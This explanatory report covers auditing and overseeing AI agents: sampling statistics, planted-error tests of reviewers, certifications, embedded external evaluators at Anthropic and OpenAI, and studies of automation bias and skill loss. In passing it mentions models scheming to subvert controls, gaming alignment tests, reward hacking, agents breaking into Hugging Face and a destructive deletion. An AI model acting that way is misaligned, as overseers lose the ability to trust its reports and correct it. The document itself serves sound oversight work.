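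A company can move some decisions from the second group to the first by writing down what it wants. If the manager keeps a list of suppliers with open disputes and forbids the agent to pay them, the reviewer can check each payment against the list. This check would catch a payment to the packaging supplier only if someone had added that supplier to the list.

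## Sampling and outside audits

Someone who knows the business can judge decisions that an automated reviewer can't, such as whether to pay a supplier early, but has time to examine only some of them. If the company picks those decisions at random, it can draw conclusions about the work nobody read. How much it can conclude depends on how many decisions the reviewer examines and how many errors the reviewer notices.

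### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the finance department's agents complete 10,000 tasks a month. An accountant picks 300 at random, checks each against the invoices and the ledger, and finds no errors. The error rate is probably low, but the sample could have missed some errors by chance.

To find out how high the rate could be, call it *p*. A randomly chosen task is correct with probability 1 − p, so all *n* tasks in a sample are correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the one for which

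(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 300 clean tasks, the limit is 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a sample of 300 would come out clean at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean this month's rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. That probability would also depend on what the accountant already knew about the agents.

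The total number of tasks hardly affects the limit unless the sample is a large part of that total. A clean sample of 300 from a million tasks also gives a limit of 1%, but that still allows for up to 10,000 bad tasks.

The calculation assumes that the accountant notices every error. Suppose instead that reviewers catch only a share *s* of errors. A task then shows an error with probability p × s, because it has to contain one and the reviewer has to notice it. Putting p × s in place of p gives

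p ≈ 3/(n × s)

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Limit on the error rate after 300 clean tasks | Bad tasks there could be among 10,000 a month | Clean tasks needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 300 |
| 50% | 2% | 200 | 600 |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | 740 | About 2,200 |

The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that professional testers stopped in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts. The last row is only an illustration, because checking finished work against invoices is a different task, and an accountant with time to do it would probably catch far more. Still, it shows that finding no errors in a sample is weak evidence if nobody knows what share of errors the reviewers catch.

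Because the limit depends on n × s, checking fewer tasks more slowly can be worthwhile. Checking 300 tasks at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. In the same time, the accountant could spend half an hour on each of 100 tasks and perhaps catch 90% of the errors, which would give a limit of 3.3%. That is much lower than 7.4%, but higher than the 2% from ten-minute checks that catch half the errors.

Reviewers will often find at least one error in the sample. With one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two it becomes about 6.3. For 300 tasks and reviewers who catch every error, the limits are then 1.6% and 2.1%. A department will understate its error rate if it corrects the errors and then counts the sample as clean, or if it draws new samples until one is clean.

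The accountant also has to select the tasks at random from a complete list, which should come from the bank or the mail server, not from the agent. If the accountant takes 300 payments from one quiet Tuesday, the result applies only to that Tuesday. A new model or new instructions can change the error rate, so a clean sample from October is weak evidence about an agent that the company updated in November.

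Some work has no agreed definition of an error. Reid and colleagues point out that checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner, and that long-term plans have no correct answer to compare with. They also find that researchers often disagree on how to measure the frequency of single-agent failures more generally. The formula still works if the company writes down what counts as an error before the review starts, but the resulting limit applies only to errors that fit that definition.

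### Rare and costly failures

An error rate counts a misfiled receipt and a large payment to a thief as one error each. If three of the 10,000 tasks are payments to thieves, a random sample of 300 has only about a 9% chance of including any of them. If the reviewers catch half of what they see, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 4%. The department would have to check about 6,300 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

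Sampling according to risk can work much better. If 200 of the tasks are payments to new or recently changed accounts, the accountant could check all 200, phone the suppliers, and choose another 100 tasks at random from the remaining 9,800. The total is still 300 checks. If all three thefts involved new accounts, the accountant would examine them all.

Concentrating the review on payments weakens the conclusion about the other tasks, since finding no errors in 100 of them only puts an upper limit of 3% on their error rate. The error rate for payments also can't be applied to all tasks. Ten errors among the 200 payments would be 5% of that group but only 0.1% of the month's tasks.

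Sampling by risk works when the company knows in advance what a serious failure looks like and its records contain the details needed to sort the tasks. It would not catch a failure nobody had thought of, such as an agent paying an old supplier twice. Only the random part of the sample could catch that, so it is worth keeping even when reviewers seem to find nothing in it.

Financial auditors sometimes sample individual euros at random instead of whole transactions, which makes a €42,000 payment ten times as likely to be selected as a €4,200 one. This directs attention to large payments without anyone having to list the risks. But the method misses an invoice that the agent forgot to pay, because it isn't in the payment records, and an email that offends a customer, because it has no amount.

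Finding errors reduces harm only if someone changes something as a result. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where people study many outputs and then redesign the system or the work around it. Sampling is mostly systemic oversight. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and by that standard a department that files its monthly results without changing the agent's instructions has gained very little. They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An accountant who signs off the sample each month but can't suspend the agent is in that position.

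### Testing the reviewers

The limit depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch, which most companies would have to guess. They could estimate it better by testing reviewers with planted errors, as they would test an automated reviewer. Someone outside the review team could copy finished tasks, change a figure or an account number in each copy, and mix the copies into the samples. The agent never acts on the copies, so no money moves, and the department leaves them out when it calculates the error rate.

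Suppose the department plants 40 errors over a few months and the reviewers catch 20. The best estimate of s, the share of errors they catch, is 50%, but with so few errors the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. A cautious department would use a third, which would raise the limit after 300 clean tasks from 2% to 3%.

The average catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. If 20 of the planted errors were wrong figures and 20 were missing invoices, the reviewers might have caught 18 of the first and two of the second. For missing invoices, s would be 10%, and finding none in 300 tasks would show only that fewer than about one task in ten had a missing invoice. The planted errors therefore need to include omissions. Obvious errors are easy to invent, but they inflate the reviewers' catch rate.

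Two accountants can also check the same tasks without seeing each other's notes. If one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the first caught 10 of the second's 15, or about 67%. This method needs no planted errors, but it overstates how much reviewers catch if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

The reconstruction test that Reid and colleagues suggest checks the records as well as the reviewers. The finance department could pick a payment from the bank's log and give a reviewer the stored records but not the agent's work report. The reviewer would have half an hour to find out who set the task, where the account number came from, which rules applied and when someone could have stopped the payment.

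The right answers for ordinary jobs may be unknown, so the department could include some test jobs that it ran itself and whose history it knows. In one, for example, a change of bank details might arrive in the second of two emails. If a reviewer can't find the second email, there is a gap in the records. A reviewer who confidently names the first email is a bigger worry, because an investigator could make the same mistake after a real theft. Asking two people to reconstruct the same job separately would help expose such mistakes.

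If reviewers correctly reconstruct all 20 jobs in a random sample, up to 15% of all jobs could still be untraceable, by the rule of three at 95% confidence.

### What certificates cover

A company that wants an outsider's opinion can pay for certification. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks, written procedures and followed them. A SOC 2 report, which software companies often show their customers, gives an accountant's opinion on controls over areas including security and confidentiality. The more demanding version assesses whether those controls worked over a period of months.

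Neither sampling nor an outside audit mainly tests whether an agent's work is correct. Suppose a control requires a manager to approve every payment above €5,000. An auditor might pick 25 such payments and find an approval for each. By the rule of three, up to 12% of all such payments could still lack one.

AIUC-1, a standard launched in 2025 specifically for AI agents, includes technical tests, such as trying to make an agent leak data or follow malicious instructions. These tests come closer to measuring what an agent does, but the finance department would still need to know which version of the agent the auditor tested and with what tools and permissions. A certificate for a provider's product doesn't cover the instructions that the department wrote for it. The company behind AIUC-1 also works on insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to care about real losses, though it also profits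 if more companies seek certificates.

Some of the risks that AI laboratories worry about have no agreed test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. A finance department's payments are easier to audit, because an accountant can say exactly what makes a payment wrong.

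### Outside assessors at Anthropic

Outside testers used to receive a new model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. An outsider can't check those procedures by testing the model alone.

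In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, ran a pilot assessment of risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

Anthropic went further in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team to help close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing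 resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat too favorable, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't choose to remove its examiners.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, who says that the quality of an assessment depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Tests that rely on confidential data are difficult to repeat, since a second group would need the same access to check the result.

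### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors, each with a separate job: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would detect it. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for such behaviour in training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of its models. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

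METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. It can sample transcripts from the run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. By the earlier arithmetic, if METR read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no misbehaviour, up to 0.1% of the run's transcripts could still contain some, even if its reviewers missed nothing in the sample. In a run of ten million transcripts, that would be up to 10,000.

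Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less of an independent opinion than the other three assessments do.

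Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms. The table compares both sets with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests |
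| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Two reports; remarks by employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results about internal-only models |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
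| What the assessor can say about the limits | Whether it considers a redaction justified | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz therefore argues that OpenAI has not kept Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's arrangement, though he welcomes the agreements and considers the four assessors good choices. He accepts that the agreements may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

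Limited access has already caused a dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, according to Apollo, and that Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. If so, a final report of no subversion would be weak evidence that there was none. Apollo has the right to describe the limits on its work, so readers will at least be able to tell if the evidence is weak.

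The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters for a similar reason. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Transluce can examine at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has released. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access or redactions.

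Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI approves its staff, and the two organisations plan a larger assessment in early 2027. An assessor that hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for evaluators from the AI Evaluator Forum, which helps because readers can compare them with those of other assessments.

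### What redaction did to one report

METR's first results from Anthropic show how much redaction can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

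METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers, which is plausible, but readers can't check whether that reason applies to each passage. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement, much as a manager without the transcript has to rely on a work report.

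Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, whereas the October terms limit redactions to narrow categories. METR had started work in August, which may explain the difference. Its next reports should show whether the newer terms allow METR to publish more of the evidence.

METR was still able to disagree publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without access to a private version of the risk report and other internal data could hardly have made that criticism with much confidence.

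### Audits for ordinary companies

All these assessors examine AI laboratories. Agents in ordinary companies seldom get such scrutiny, and METR's findings about Anthropic can't show whether a finance department's own agent phones suppliers before paying a new account. The METR assessment alone took about 27 weeks of one person's work, far more specialist time than a medium-sized company is likely to get.

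But such a company may already have an outside accountant who audits its books. For a modest extra fee, the accountant could sample the agents' payments, plant a few errors for the internal reviewers to find, and try to reconstruct some finished jobs. The company could also borrow two terms from Transluce's agreement. The accountant would list every record the company refused to provide, and send the full findings to the board as well as to the manager who runs the agents.

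## Reliance on agent output and the skill to check it

*Over-trust* means relying on an agent's output more than its reliability and the stakes justify. A manager can sensibly leave an agent to sort receipts, where mistakes are rare and cost little. In a paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-trust "misuse" and the opposite mistake, neglecting a system that would help, "disuse". An outside accountant can measure how many planted errors a company's reviewers miss, but the company still has to decide how much checking is worth paying for.

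### When a check is worth its cost

On average, a check pays for itself when

error rate × loss × detection rate > cost of the check

Suppose an uncaught wrong payment costs the company €5,000, an accountant's check catches 60% of wrong payments, and each check costs €40. If the agent gets 2% of payments wrong, a check saves an average of 0.02 × €5,000 × 0.6 = €60, so it is worth doing. At an error rate of 1%, it saves only €30, which is less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 40 ÷ (5,000 × 0.6), or about 1.3%.

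| Agent's error rate | Average loss a check prevents | Does a €40 check pay? | Wrong payments that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | €120 | Yes | 16 |
| 2% | €60 | Yes | 8 |
| 1% | €30 | No | 10 |
| 0.5% | €15 | No | 5 |

A company that follows this rule will check a better agent less. When the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, the company stops checking, and its suppliers see slightly more wrong payments than before. The company is still better off, because its average cost per payment, counting both checks and losses, falls from €80 to €50.

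*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to check an agent's work. Each extra minute of checking turns up fewer errors than the last, so a sensible reviewer spends less time on a more reliable agent. As long as checking is still worth the time, the reviewer misses the same number of errors per thousand tasks however good the agent is, so a better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate. This exact result depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly people find errors, but the tendency to check more reliable agents less is more general.

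The rule works only if the manager knows the error rate. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, and the reviewer believes errors are ten times rarer than they are. In Lijo's model, the reviewer saves about 12 minutes per task, but the company loses 33.5 minutes overall once it has dealt with the extra errors. Too much caution wastes less time. If the reviewer believes errors are ten times more common than they are, the loss is only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When he told the reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

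People adjust to errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people drew diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. But at an error rate of 1 or 2%, a manager may see no errors for months, and learns nothing about the error rate from payments nobody checks. By the rule of three, the accountant would need about 225 checks that found no errors to show that the error rate was below the 1.3% break-even point, or 375 if each check catches only 60% of errors.

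The person deciding whether to check may also not bear the full loss. If the finance department's budget absorbs only €500 of the €5,000, a check at a 2% error rate saves the department €6 and costs it €40. A manager who knows the exact error rate could therefore still skip a check that is worthwhile for the company as a whole. Charging the full loss to the department would give the manager a reason to check, which training in scepticism would not do.

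### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of the thinking about why people supervise machines badly comes from factories and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask that operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

An operator who only watches gets little practice. Bainbridge argued that people develop knowledge of a process by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and that they recall it more easily if they use it often. She worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. A bookkeeper who has matched invoices by hand for ten years may notice that a supplier has never before billed mid-month, while a successor who has only supervised the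 agent may miss it.

Operators also need to know what is currently happening, an understanding researchers now call *situation awareness*. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who responds to an alarm has no such preparation, and a manager who opens the payment queue once a week is in much the same position.

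Two other problems are easy to confuse. *Complacency* means monitoring a system less closely because it has worked well for a long time, as when a manager doesn't open the packaging supplier's invoice. *Automation bias* means accepting a system's suggestion despite information that contradicts it, as when the manager opens the invoice, sees that the account number has changed, and assumes the agent had a good reason.

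Trying harder won't necessarily prevent complacency. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help much, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

An experiment with radiologists shows how strong automation bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

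Bainbridge bases her paper's argument on industrial practice and earlier experiments, not a new study. Some of the skills she discusses, such as adjusting a valve smoothly, have no close equivalent in an office. Her points about knowledge and attention apply better to office work, as does her observation that a person can hardly judge the decisions of a computer that decides better than they do.

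### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. All 17 used agents for work, most of them daily.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent began. They wrote standing instructions, blocked certain actions and drafted plans with the agent, sometimes including code to show what they wanted. They rarely watched it work, probably in part because they gave it small tasks. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often using four shortcuts.

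Many people treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. One person looked only at the plan and the outcome and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Relying on the plan is understandable because it is much shorter than a transcript and easier to correct, but the agent writes it before meeting any obstacles, such as the login problem that led to the PocketOS deletion.

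Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed the agent's output for anything odd. The equivalent in a finance department would be accepting a spending report because its table adds up.

The remaining shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the output is correct, but models tend to make the same mistakes.

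Even simple changes became harder in code the developers hadn't written. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, developers had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce too much for anyone to review in full. By the checking rule, the shortcuts could be justified for a prototype but not for a live payment system, and some of the developers made that distinction. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. The study can't show how often the shortcuts let errors through, because it relied on developers' accounts of their own work.

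### Checks that miss the error

*Looks Fine to Me* measured how well such checks work. Its 36 participants, who had at least basic Python programming skills, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants were warned that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%.

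In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but in 23 of these the checking was too general to help, such as running the supplied example again. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. To think of that test, they had to consider what could go wrong with refunds. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a fault but didn't recognise it.

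Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five after 34 of the 43 misses, so a manager can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which work needs a second look. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds in offices, a company checking an agent's accounting work would do better with reviewers who know accounting than with reviewers who know the agent.

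Physicians also have trouble with plausible errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. About 70% of both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

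The training evidently didn't fully protect the physicians, although the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group. Both groups had AI advice, so the result also doesn't show that physicians would have done better without it. The advice contained errors in half of the cases, far more than a good current model would make. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but physicians might be even less likely to suspect them.

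### Does the skill wear away?

The evidence on skill loss is more mixed. In an experiment by Shen and Tamkin, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI help. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) reports that those with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Among those with AI, developers who delegated the work tended to learn less than those who used the AI to understand it, but they chose how to use it, so other differences between them could explain why some learned less.

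In a proctored experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations. Those who had used it to produce text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

Both experiments studied people learning something new. To find out whether experts lose skills they already have, researchers would need to follow them for months or years. The best-known attempt is a 2025 study of colonoscopies in several hospitals. After the hospitals introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out why critics dispute that the doctors had lost skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients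 before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly. The study was also a comparison over time, not a randomised trial. The result is a reason to measure skill in other professions, but not to assume that bookkeepers, for example, would also see their detection rate fall by a fifth.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

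In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) combine these concerns, arguing that extended use of AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them and that current products make this worse. Their evidence varies considerably from one step of the argument to the next.

| Step in the argument | Evidence about AI agents | Evidence from older automation and chatbots |
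|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more plans, actions and text than a user can follow | Interviews with developers | Research on people overloaded by automated systems |
| Users approve out of habit or rely on shortcuts | Interviews and reports of approval fatigue | Experiments on automation bias |
| Users practise the work less, so their skills fade or never develop | Mostly developers' own impressions | Studies of automation, and of people who write essays with a chatbot |
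| With less skill and situation awareness, users miss errors and struggle to take over | Developers' difficulties with code they didn't write | Decades of research on operators of automated systems |
| Developers train agents on users' approvals, so agents learn to produce work that is easy to approve | None that tests the whole loop | Research showing that users prefer chatbots that flatter them |

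Evidence from work with agents is strongest for the early steps, though not all of it is independent, since Passi also co-wrote the interview study. Loss of skill is plausible with agents too, but most of the evidence comes from studies that compare people who delegated a task to a chatbot with people who did it unaided. To show that *overseeing* an agent erodes skill, a study would have to compare people who check its work carefully with similar people who do the work themselves. An accountant who traces an agent's figures back to the contract is still reading contracts, and may keep more skill than one who only clicks "approve".

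Mitchell and colleagues describe the last step as a risk they have not observed. If a provider counted each approval as a success, tired managers would reward confident summaries, as graders may already reward overclaims. Those summaries would then make the next manager less careful. The provider could break the loop by comparing a sample of approvals with what happened afterwards, so that approving a payment to a thief counted as a failure.

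A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. Mitchell and colleagues make this distinction in reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. People also can't easily learn from mistakes they don't find out about. Someone who clicks on a useless search result knows it within seconds, but a manager who approves a wrong payment may not hear about it for six weeks, and may never hear about a missed discount.

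### When human review makes things worse

Even a skilled reviewer can add errors. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 1,000 payments wrong. A reviewer checks them all and fixes six of the errors, but wrongly changes 1% of the 990 correct payments, or about ten. The company has paid for 1,000 checks and ends up with about 14 wrong payments instead of ten. The checking rule leaves out these added errors, which matter more as the agent improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct work to spoil.

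Medicine offers some evidence that people working with a more accurate AI can do worse than the AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with AI than without it, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that physicians with AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

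This also happens outside medicine. A review of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, probably because people can't reliably tell when the AI is right and so reject some good advice along with the bad. Bainbridge made the same point about people judging a computer that outperforms them.

Automation bias may also do little harm in ordinary use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's opinion in only 0.6% of observations, and gained accuracy more often. However, that is a share of all observations, and the AI's advice may have been correct in most of them, so the figure doesn't show how often pathologists followed the AI when it was wrong.

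These results are a good argument against having people redo work that an agent does better from the same information. They are less relevant to checks that bring in new information. The physicians and GPT-4 worked from the same written cases, whereas a bookkeeper who phones the packaging supplier learns something the agent didn't know. A reviewer who can pause a payment and ask a question will also do less damage than one who overrules the agent on instinct.

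### Which remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures for developers and employers. Few have evidence from people who oversee agents.

*Deliberate friction* makes people stop and think before they accept an agent's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several kinds of prompt with people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People who had to examine the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered "what if" questions missed the most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. People who examined assumptions did not miss significantly fewer errors than people who had no prompt. The wording of a prompt therefore matters, and a badly chosen one might do harm.

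More specific warnings have worked better. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The light gave them new information as well as a reason to pause, and the trial can't separate the two effects. In a finance department, the closest equivalent would be a red mark beside any payment to a recently changed account.

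It is less clear that better displays help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were correct. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People found errors faster with it. Their accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% with the ordinary display, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few people. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. The green check marks beside each requirement may have reassured them, even when the agent had ticked one wrongly.

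A reviewer who forms a view before seeing the agent's answer can compare the two. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

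When a physician's own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and every physician answered first, so the study can't show whether answering first helped. It does suggest that a reviewer who has formed a view still needs to read the AI's sources critically. For example, a thief's email with new bank details would seem to be strong support for an agent's payment to that account.

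Employers could also rotate people between supervising agents and other work. Attention falls during long sessions of approval prompts, so shorter shifts are worth trying. However, none of these studies measured whether rotation helps people catch more errors.

Practice without the agent is the oldest proposal. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. The recent evidence is indirect. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when they had less to lose by asking. Their skill development depended more on how much independent reasoning they kept doing than on how often they asked. A short session of puzzles is very different from years of bookkeeping, but the result at least supports giving people work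 they have to think through themselves.

Planted errors, which the finance department might already use to measure its reviewers, could also keep those reviewers alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed half of the hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect fades this quickly, an occasional planted error won't keep anyone alert for a month. Participants also improved from 28% to 51% between the two halves of the study, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Practice may explain some of that, but prompt feedback is easy enough to include anyway. Bainbridge warned against raising a system's apparent failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The company should therefore tell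 reviewers that it plants errors, and soon afterwards tell them which ones were planted.

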